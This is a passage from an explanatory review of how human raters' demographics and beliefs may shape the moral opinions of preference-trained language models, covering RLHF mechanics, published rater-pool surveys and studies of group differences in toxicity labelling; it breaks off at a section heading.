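# Rater demographics and the moral opinions of preference-trained language models

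## How human ratings enter a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as language models and get much of their manner from a later round of training, in which people judge the model's output. They decide which of two answers is better, whether an answer is safe, or whether a sentence is offensive. These people, who do the work for pay or as recruits to a study, are called raters. All the raters whose judgements go into one dataset make up its rater pool.

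Raters are hired as workers rather than sampled to represent the public. This raises the suspicion that a chatbot's moral opinions are partly the opinions of the people who rated it. A moral opinion here means the position expressed in a model's answer to a question that calls for a value judgement. The term doesn't imply that the model holds beliefs. Testing the suspicion requires tracing how a rating, once given, changes what a model writes.

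### From base model to chatbot

The standard method dates from 2022, when OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps: train the model on written demonstrations, train a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the first model to give answers that score highly on the second. An invented example illustrates each step, using the prompt "Should the law let a doctor help a terminally ill patient to die?"

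The three steps start from a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word of a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Given the question, a base model may not answer. It may instead add three more exam questions on medical ethics or continue as a forum thread, because such text often follows a question like this. When the continuation does take a position, the position varies from one sample to the next, but some positions are already more probable than others before any human ratings are used.

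Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to answer prompts. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, about 13,000 in the case of InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of those answers word by word. A rater who is given a question about assisted dying has to argue for it, argue against it or describe both sides. The rater's moral views can therefore enter the model at this stage, before raters compare any answers.

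Next, the developers have the SFT model produce several answers to each prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Suppose the question is whether assisted dying should be legal. Answer A is yes, for a dying adult of sound mind, provided two doctors confirm that the person meets these conditions. Answer B is no, because the law should protect people who might feel pressure to die and because palliative care can relieve most suffering. The rater picks A.

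Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. To save money, they had a single rater judge most comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a more common layout puts a scale between competing answers, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. Developers then usually reduce the rater's mark to a plain A or B, which loses a good deal of information. A rater who dislikes both answers may still have to choose one, and a rater who picks A for its clearer prose leaves the same record as one who picks it on principle.

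### The reward model

Raters cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to score answers in their place. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs this number instead of a word.

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the formula becomes:

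P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 69 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores does not change it.

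Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B, so a choice the reward model did not predict changes the scores more than one it did. The formula does not include who the rater is, so a pool of raters split over assisted dying still produces one score per answer.

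The reward model then has to score answers that no rater has read, so one rater's choice can affect scores on other questions. After training on a pair in which the rater chose A over B, the model might give higher scores to answers that stress a patient's right to choose, including answers to a question about refusing a blood transfusion. Or it might only give higher scores to shorter answers, because A was shorter. A single pair is compatible with both patterns, and it takes many other pairs to distinguish them.

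### Optimizing against the score

The last step is reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things out and adjusts towards whatever earns more reward. With a reward model built on human judgements as the source of the reward, the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part at this stage. For InstructGPT it ran on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The aim of the training is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

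E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the score of that answer. E is the expected value, or average, over all the prompts and the answers the model tends to give. The model in training is π, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and π_start is a frozen copy of the model from before this step, normally the SFT model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_start. To compute it, divide each answer's probability under π by its probability under π_start, take the logarithm, and average over π's own answers. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π_start.

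*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is reliable only on answers like those the raters saw, and without the penalty the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

Suppose the SFT model gave answer A in 20 of every 100 attempts and the model in training now gives it in 40. The probability of A has doubled, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the reward for A is its score of 1.2 minus 0.69 times β. If β is 0.1, the reward is 1.13, and training continues to favor A. If β is 2, the reward falls to −0.18. The same ratings can therefore change a model a lot or hardly at all, depending on β, which has nothing to do with the raters.

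Two common variants change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the reward and the penalty but compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. It therefore does not need the extra network that the usual algorithm trains to estimate the expected reward.

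Preference training means any training that moves a model towards answers judged better, including RLHF and DPO. In current models it is one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes recipes with many rounds, in which a growing share of the computation goes to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. No program can check a moral opinion about assisted dying, so the training signal for such questions has to come from demonstrations, written principles or somebody's preferences.

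The rater may also be another language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle from a written list. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, but notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July of that year, lists three jobs for which the company engages workers through data platforms: "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

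### What raters judge

Studies of raters cover several different tasks, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

The oldest task is labelling text. A rater reads a comment, often one that a person wrote online, and marks whether it is toxic or hateful. Developers use these labels to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They can then use a classifier to remove documents from a language model's training data or to test what a finished model writes. Anthropic lists classification among its methods for cleaning and filtering training data but does not specify the categories. If a comment calls doctors who assist a death "killers", one rater might see abuse of a profession and another a blunt statement of a widely held moral view. If the label is "toxic" and a filter acts on it, the base model is trained on fewer texts that argue in those terms, so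 the rating affects the model before any preference training.

In a second task, the rater judges the safety of a single chatbot answer by reading it in its conversation and deciding whether the chatbot should have given it. For example, a user might write that her father has motor neurone disease and ask about the clinics and paperwork involved in travelling to Switzerland for an assisted death. A rater who regards assisted dying as a legitimate choice may find a factual answer safe, even kind, while one who regards it as suicide may mark the same answer as dangerous.

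To evaluate answers, Ouyang and colleagues had raters apply yes-or-no flags such as "Gives harmful advice", "Denigrates a protected class" and "Expresses moral judgment". They had earlier asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The narrower flags are easier to apply, but a rater still has to decide what counts as harmful advice.

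Raters also compare answers, and their preferences are used to train a reward model. The moral content of these comparisons can be incidental too. Suppose someone asks for help with a eulogy for a grandfather who chose an assisted death. In one draft he "died on his own terms", and in the other he "took his own life". The rater's instructions may mention only helpfulness and good writing, and the rater may sincerely believe they chose on style, but the preferred phrase still gains reward. Across a large dataset, small wording choices like this could teach a model more about assisted dying than the few prompts explicitly about it.

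### The claim under test

Philosophers have put the suspicion about raters in general terms. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that raters' background knowledge and their social, cultural and political perspectives may significantly influence the model, and that a pool with too little diversity may produce one geared to a narrow set of expectations. As a causal claim about moral opinions, this has four links:

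1. Rater pools are skewed, so that some groups supply a larger share of the judgements than their share of the public.
2. Groups label differently: given the same text or the same pair of answers, their members tend to reach different judgements.
3. Training preserves the difference, so that a model trained on one group's judgements differs from a model trained on another's.
4. The difference appears in the model's moral opinions, and not only in its length, tone or readiness to refuse.

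A rater pool can differ from the public without skewing the ratings. For example, a pool might have twice the public's share of people under 35. If younger and older raters choose between two answers about assisted dying in the same proportions, the age difference doesn't affect the ratings on that question. The two groups might choose alike because they agree about assisted dying, or because the developers' instructions tell them what to prefer. Lambert considers it an open question in the field whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

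Suppose instead that the younger raters choose A far more often than the older ones. The trained language model may still not reflect this difference. Pairs like this one may be a small part of a dataset that is mostly recipes, e-mails and summaries, where both age groups prefer the clearer answer, so the reward model may learn to reward clarity and little else. Even if the reward model does learn the difference, a high β can keep the language model close to its starting point.

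A difference between rater groups that survives training may also affect behavior other than the model's moral opinions. A model tuned on the younger raters' choices might be chattier and refuse less than one tuned on the older raters' choices, but take the same position on assisted dying because the SFT demonstrations or a later round of training had fixed it.

One also cannot infer who the raters were from a model's opinion. A model that favours legal assisted dying, as the younger raters in this example do, may have acquired that view from its pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues attribute a model's behaviour to the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the training method together. Within the fine-tuning data, they count their own labelling instructions and their customers' prompts as influences alongside the raters' preferences. A resemblance between a model and its raters is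 therefore weak evidence that the raters caused it. Changing whose judgements go into the training data while holding everything else fixed would provide stronger evidence.

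## Who the raters are

The claim that raters shape a model's moral opinions starts with the make-up of rater pools. Most of what outsiders know about these pools dates from 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a short description of people who had rated text for them. Those people worked on models that are now several generations old, but writers still cite the descriptions as if they applied to the raters behind today's chatbots.

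### The InstructGPT contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank answers for InstructGPT. Some came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and others from Scale AI, which supplies data workers to AI developers. All had passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied.

About 74 percent of the 19 raters were under 35, and none was 65 or older. About 89 percent had an undergraduate or master's degree. 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi, and 17 percent American, and seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe, accounted for 5 percent each. OpenAI did not ask about their politics or religion.

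The nationality percentages are consistent with only 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. The nationalities of the remaining 22 contractors are unknown, so Filipinos could have made up anywhere from 10 to 65 percent of the pool.

A narrower estimate requires an assumption about who replied. If the 18 were a random draw from the 40, any total from 4 to 16 Filipinos would be compatible with the survey at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, which puts the Filipino share between 10 and 40 percent. The same calculation puts the share of raters under 35 between 55 and 85 percent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most raters were under 35, but not to rank the nationalities. The absence of older raters is also uncertain, because if four of the 40 had been 65 or older, a random 19 would have missed all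 four about one time in 15. The draw may not have been random, since contractors who liked the work had more reason to fill in a survey about it.

Later writers have drawn more from the survey than it supports. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's raters as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi and puts the two nationalities at half of all its crowd workers. In the survey, they made up eight of 18 people, on one project. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers publish about this kind of training, locates 53 percent of the raters in Southeast Asia. That figure comes from the question about ethnicity, not residence. The published list of ethnicities also has no South Asian category, so some of the ten people who chose "Southeast Asian" may have been Bangladeshis picking the nearest option.

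OpenAI had run a similar survey on an earlier project, in which raters compared summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. For that project the company had used Upwork, Scale and a third supplier, Lionbridge. Of the 21 people who replied, 45 percent were American, 30 percent were Filipino and none were Bangladeshi; 62 percent were women. The samples are too small to prove that the national mix changed between the two projects, but the difference is a reason not to treat either group as representative of OpenAI's raters in general.

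Whether a pool like this is skewed also depends on the population it is compared with. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so a pool that is 17 percent American has too many to represent the world and far too few to represent the United States. The InstructGPT respondents were young and highly educated compared with either population, and none was Chinese.

### Anthropic's and Google's pools

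Anthropic relied mainly on about 30 people for its first large preference dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about half came from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers lived in the United States and held the site's "Master" qualification. Chalkidis reports that all the raters were US-based and 68 percent were White.

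The make-up of this pool may have mattered more than the make-up of OpenAI's, because Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. Bai and colleagues let them use their own common sense to decide what counted as helpful or harmless. They also wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models should behave, and suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build such datasets instead.

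A headcount of raters can also misrepresent whose judgements fill a dataset. The Mechanical Turk half of Anthropic's pool supplied 80 to 85 percent of the comparisons in a typical week. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports a sharper imbalance in a related Anthropic project, where 324 US crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. About 50 of them produced about 80 percent of the attacks, on average roughly twenty times as many each as the others. If those 50 differed from the rest in age or outlook, a survey that counts everyone once, as all the published surveys do, would describe the data poorly.

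The same project compared the 115 workers who answered its survey with the US census. The share who were White was close to that of the population (79 percent against 75.8 percent), but the share with a college degree was about twice as high (66 percent against 32.9 percent).

Google's *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a chatbot model of that name, reports the demographics of 116 US raters, supplied by a vendor, who judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Google took particular care to recruit a representative group. The raters were 41 percent White, 27 percent Black and 13 percent American Indian or Alaska Native, which is several times that last group's share of the US population. However, only 4 percent were 65 or older, and 77 percent had at least a two-year college degree. A later Google study, *STAR* (2024), paid people to attack a chatbot and then rate the results. It used only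 US residents, citing logistical reasons, and 1 percent of them were 65 or older.

| Pool | Country | Age | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (21 replies) | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 67% under 40, none 60 or older | 85% |
| InstructGPT (19 replies from about 40) | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 74% under 35, none 65 or older | 89% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless (about 30 main workers) | United States | about 80% aged 45 or younger | over 70% |
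| LaMDA safety raters (116) | United States | 45% under 35, 4% 65 or older | 77%, including associate degrees |
| STAR | United States | 51% under 35, 1% 65 or older | not published |

The five pools differ widely in nationality. All of them underrepresent older people, and the four with figures on education consist mostly of graduates.

### How the skew arises

Developers do not usually choose the demographic mix of their raters directly. It is largely a by-product of where they look for workers and what they require of them. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI could not, for legal reasons, hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

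The vendor's location has the most visible effect on who the raters are. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, used a vendor's raters, of whom 56 percent were in India, 24 percent in Nigeria, 8 percent each in Brazil and Pakistan, and 4 percent in Ethiopia. None were in the United States or Europe. The percentages are all multiples of four, so the pool may have been as small as 25 people. These raters judged computer use, not moral questions, but they are an example of the kind of pool a vendor can supply in 2026.

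Nearly all of this work is in English. Developers who require only fluency can recruit graduates in Lagos, Manila and Bangalore, while those who require English as a first language get a very different group. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset of sentences rated for warmth and competence, all the raters gave English as their primary language. About 95 percent were born in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74 percent were White.

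Moral questions do not always attract a broader pool of raters. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) had 61 people compare ways out of moral dilemmas, some written by humans and some by models. About 92 percent came from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia or South Africa, and all had a degree. Their ages were more varied, ranging from 22 to 73, with 5 percent aged 65 or older. These raters evaluated finished models and did not train them, but a developer who recruited the same way for training data would get a similar group.

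Developers are also limited to hiring people who have signed up to the platform they use. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study that put 75 percent of Mechanical Turk's workers in the United States and 16 percent in India. The paper uses these figures because its researchers had not asked their own raters for demographic details. But platform-wide figures may be a poor guide to the raters a developer ends up with. Anthropic's 2022 raters, for example, came partly from Mechanical Turk, but Anthropic took only Americans with a particular qualification and then kept the ones who did the most work.

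The same dollar rate is worth far more in Dhaka than in Denver, so it attracts people with different job options in each place. Developers also pay some raters by the hour and others by the task. Anthropic's red-teaming project paid $20 an hour on Upwork, but on Mechanical Turk it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying by the task favours people who can work quickly and for long stretches, which may be one reason so few workers produced so much of the data.

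Using volunteers instead of paid workers does not remove the problem. A separate group, mostly volunteers and including Google employees, produced the conversations that LaMDA's safety raters judged. This group was younger and better educated than the paid pool. In it, 56 percent were between 25 and 34, 91 percent had a degree, and nobody was 65 or older.

### Politics and religion

To learn whether its raters' views on assisted dying resembled the public's, a developer would probably ask about their politics and religion before their age. Neither of OpenAI's surveys covered politics or religion, and LaMDA's tables have no entry for either. STAR did record its participants' religion, so developers can collect this information.

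Academic researchers rarely ask either, or at least rarely publish the answers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how papers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, describe their raters. The study used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating tasks from 1,603 papers. For tasks from 2022 to 2025, papers reported figures on raters' political orientation in 0.7 percent of cases, country of origin in 2.9 percent and age in 7.3 percent. The study did not look for religion.

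The figure for politics is based on 14 tasks. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked the language model's extraction against 72 hand-coded tasks, but none of these reported raters' politics, so the check could not show how reliably the model finds tasks that do. Their search terms also favoured papers that discuss human rating prominently, so the true rate across the field may be even lower.

There is little direct evidence about Anthropic's raters, but political scientists have studied workers on Mechanical Turk, one of the platforms they came from. Studies in the 2010s generally found American workers there more liberal and less religious than national survey samples. If Anthropic's raters resembled other Americans on the site, they leaned the same way. This is a guess, because there were only about 30 raters and half of them came from Upwork.

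The platform studies are hardly any help with InstructGPT, because most of the raters who gave a nationality were not American. Nationality is a poor substitute, since a young graduate who earns a living online in English may not share the average outlook of their country. The pool might still be more religious than an American one, as most Filipinos are Catholic and most Bangladeshis are Muslim. The familiar picture of raters as secular and liberal could be right for some pools and badly wrong for others, and none of the surveys described here can settle the question.

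### What developers disclose now

Developers have disclosed less about their raters since 2022. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The review covered models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. One of its ten questions was how each developer hires, selects and prepares raters. For recent models, Chalkidis found no information on who the raters were.

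OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT but gave no new information about raters for GPT-4 or later models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and explained how it tested candidates who wrote demonstrations, but did not publish the number of raters or their demographics. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference data. The Gemma and Qwen documents contain nothing about hiring.

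Anthropic does not describe its data workers, though its 2024 documentation for Claude 3 lists the jobs they do. Chalkidis found a similar statement in the May 2025 documentation for Claude 4.

Chalkidis considers several reasons for the decline. Developers may be protecting trade secrets, or they may think their methods of collecting human feedback are too familiar to describe again. Their reports now concentrate on reasoning and new capabilities, and developers also use more feedback from AI. None of these reasons implies that the rater pools have become more or less skewed. Outsiders couldn't tell if a developer had recruited a broad and careful sample last year.

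Journalists have reported some details that the companies leave out. Chalkidis cites reports since 2023 that companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. In the best known, Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine described workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for an OpenAI filter, which is a different job from ranking answers. Kenyan is not among the 18 known nationalities in the InstructGPT survey. A developer may have separate pools of workers for different tasks, so a survey of one pool can leave out whole countries.

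### Experts, users and models as raters

The kind of people who rate has also been changing. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, crowdsourcing, in which researchers recruit workers through an open platform, fell from 46.7 to 25.0 percent of tasks. The share of tasks that used highly expert raters rose from 19.2 to 37.2 percent. The tasks come from research papers, not company projects, so they indicate a trend in the field rather than the make-up of any laboratory's rater pool.

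The papers also appear to report education more often, for 47 percent of tasks in the later period compared with 22 percent in the earlier one. Much of that rise may be an artefact, because the language model was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. Of the 894 later tasks marked as reporting education, 708 could have qualified for that reason alone.

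Earlier rater pools happened to include many graduates, but expert recruitment makes a degree a requirement. The vendor for *OSWorld-Pro* generally looked for a bachelor's degree or higher, even for raters in its "non-technical" pool. The qualification may have nothing to do with the moral questions that an expert ends up judging. A physician hired to check medical answers is well placed to spot a wrong dose. If her next prompt is about whether the law should allow assisted dying, her training gives her relevant knowledge but no special authority on the moral question, and her preference still enters the data.

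Ordinary users rate answers too. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and Lodoen and Orchard presume that OpenAI uses these choices to train later reward models. If so, no vendor selects these raters. Such a pool could be far larger and more international than any group of contractors, but it would contain only people who use the product and bother to answer. Frequent users would also have more chances to rate responses.

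AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model in individual comparisons. Meta's report on Llama 3, which Chalkidis quotes, states that most of its training data was already model-generated in 2024. A model has no age, nationality or religion to survey, but it may have been trained on human ratings. If a developer used one model to judge answers for its successor, the people who had rated for the older model could influence comparisons they never saw. The documentation that Chalkidis reviewed is too sparse to trace that influence to particular raters.

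## Rater identity and labels of toxic or offensive text

An unrepresentative rater pool changes the labels only if its members judge text differently from the people missing from it. The oldest evidence on this concerns online comments that raters marked as toxic, offensive or hateful. Researchers have compared raters by race, sexuality, politics, religion and country, and most found some difference. The size and direction of the difference depend heavily on the text and on whether the researchers measured identity or belief.

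### The same comment in different rater pools

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of raters label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of readers' comments on news stories. The raters in one pool identified as African American, those in another as LGBTQ, and those in a control pool as neither. All lived in the United States, were between 18 and 35, and had passed a test on the labelling rules. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five raters from each pool labelled every comment. The instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion.

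In one of the comments, the writer complains that a man is "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters marked it as toxic, and none of the five African American raters did. The writer seems to be mocking people who use the word "terrorist" only for attackers with dark skin. A rater who reads it this way sees a complaint about racism, while another may see only a crude remark about skin colour. In a second comment, the writer remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters marked it as toxic, and no control rater did. The writer appears to be hinting that the killer's race explains the crime, though the comment contains no insult.

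Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and some gaps of this size would arise by chance. If every rater in both pools had an even chance of marking a comment as toxic, all five raters in one pool would disagree with all five in the other on about one in 512 comments. Among 5,000 such comments, about ten would split the pools completely even if the pools did not differ.

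The pools gave similar labels across the full set. The researchers compared the odds of each label, which are the chance that a rater applies it divided by the chance that the rater does not. The LGBTQ pool's odds of marking a comment as toxic were about 5 percent higher than the control pool's, and the African American pool's were not significantly different. The gaps were wider for threats, where the odds were 22 percent higher in the LGBTQ pool and 40 percent higher in the African American pool. For insults, the African American pool's odds were about 6 percent lower.

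Each specialized pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of comments. The specialized pool's rating was higher about as often as it was lower. Two random groups of five raters would also disagree on some comments, and Goyal and colleagues did not split the control pool in two to find out how many, so these disagreements may not mean that the pools notice different things. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71 percent mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly. The 71 percent is only a little above what one would expect, because the sample was designed so that two thirds of its comments mentioned one of the two groups.

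### Classifiers trained on each pool's labels

Goyal and colleagues then trained three classifiers, one on each pool's labels, and tested them on three sets of text with gold labels, which testers treat as correct. They also tested Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit that had far more training data. They measured the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

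| Classifier | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck, a test of hate-speech detectors | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on control labels | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on LGBTQ labels | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on African American labels | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

No pool's labels produced the best classifier on every test. The LGBTQ pool's classifier beat the control pool's on the first two sets and lost on the third, while the African American pool's did the reverse. With only one classifier per pool, it is hard to know how much of this pattern would recur in a second training run. The gold labels came from other raters, so a classifier could lose points for reproducing its own pool's judgements.

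Individual comments show more clearly how the labels may have affected the classifiers, though the researchers again picked these comments because the scores were far apart. One commenter expressed support for the LGBT cause and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The classifier trained on control labels gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.52, and the one trained on LGBTQ raters' labels gave it 0.12. Another comment gave homicide figures by race. The control classifier scored it 0.18, and the one trained on the African American pool's labels scored it 0.39.

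### Beliefs about race and free speech

Identity is only a rough guide to what a rater thinks, so Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, also measured beliefs in two studies of American workers on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five that disparaged Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swearing but no slurs. African American English is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. The researchers deliberately chose posts that clearly fit only one category, such as a complaint about mosquito bites for the swearing group.

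Raters judged each post on a five-point scale for how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into one offensiveness score. After rating the posts, the raters completed seven attitude scales. The researchers measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, on which people rate their agreement with five statements, such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States". The free-speech scale covered, among other things, whether people should be allowed to say things that others find offensive and whether platforms should remove such posts. The other scales covered the harm of hate speech, traditional values, belief in correct English, empathy and altruism.

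The table gives the main correlations between raters' attitudes and their average ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no such relationship. A dash marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | African American English: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
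| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech harms | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |

The largest correlations are for the anti-Black posts, which raters with high scores for racist beliefs found much less offensive and less racist than other raters did. Race made less difference. Black raters gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Women rated the posts as more offensive than men did, by a similar margin.

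For the posts in African American English, no rater attitude or identity predicted offensiveness ratings. The researchers had expected white raters to find the dialect more offensive than Black raters did, but they found no significant difference. Raters with racist beliefs rated the posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09). Conservative and traditionalist raters found swearing more offensive, while racist beliefs and free-speech attitudes made no detectable difference to how raters judged it.

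Some features of the study probably strengthened the correlations for anti-Black posts. Calling a post offensive is nearly the same judgement as agreeing that offensive language harms minorities, and raters answered the attitude questions just after reading the posts. To recruit enough conservatives and Black workers, the researchers also used notices whose titles emphasized free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others. These notices may have attracted people with strong opinions on both topics.

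The second study was closer to ordinary labelling work. It used 571 posts and 173 raters, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. Raters with racist beliefs again judged anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist. Conservative politics no longer predicted ratings of those posts, and neither did race. Conservatives rated posts in African American English, which could now also contain swearing or slurs, as more offensive and more racist. The gap in racism ratings was widest for posts with a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed as a friendly term.

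Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from this second study. On anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the scores were closer to the racism ratings of women, traditionalists and believers in correct English than to those of men and people who did not hold those views. The researchers call this comparison a pilot, and it does not show who labelled Perspective's training data. The anti-Black result could also have arisen because people low in racist beliefs rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist. Their ratings would then vary little, and no scorer could correlate strongly with them.

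Among the raters in the first study, racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.19 with being Black. A developer who balanced a rater pool by race alone could therefore leave most of the difference in beliefs unchanged.

### Telling raters about dialect

An earlier paper, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), connected African American English with labels of offensiveness. It examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. A program used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in the dialect. This likelihood correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

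Among tweets that raters had not labeled offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection labeled 46 percent of those in the dialect offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in English typical of white users. For the label "abusive" in the larger collection, the rates were 26 and 4.5 percent. The classifiers had learned to associate the dialect itself with offensive or abusive text.

The correlations alone do not prove that raters misjudged the dialect. The smaller collection began with a search for words from a hate speech database, which may have picked out dialect tweets with reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 1,351 tweets with separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. A control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and read instructions to treat the dialect as a clue to the author's race. A third group considered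 the author's likely race directly.

Raters in the control group said that a dialect tweet could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their judgements. This share fell to 33.1 percent when raters had information about dialect and 30.1 percent when they had information about race. The share of judgements that a tweet offended the rater personally fell from 26.9 to 18.0 percent with information about race. It fell less with information about dialect, and that change was not significant.

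Unlike the comparisons of rater groups, this experiment changed what raters knew about the author and measured the effect. It did not vary who the raters were, and about 75 percent of them were white. Some raters may have recognized that a phrase was harmless in its dialect. Others may not have wanted to seem prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise.

### Larger and more representative American samples

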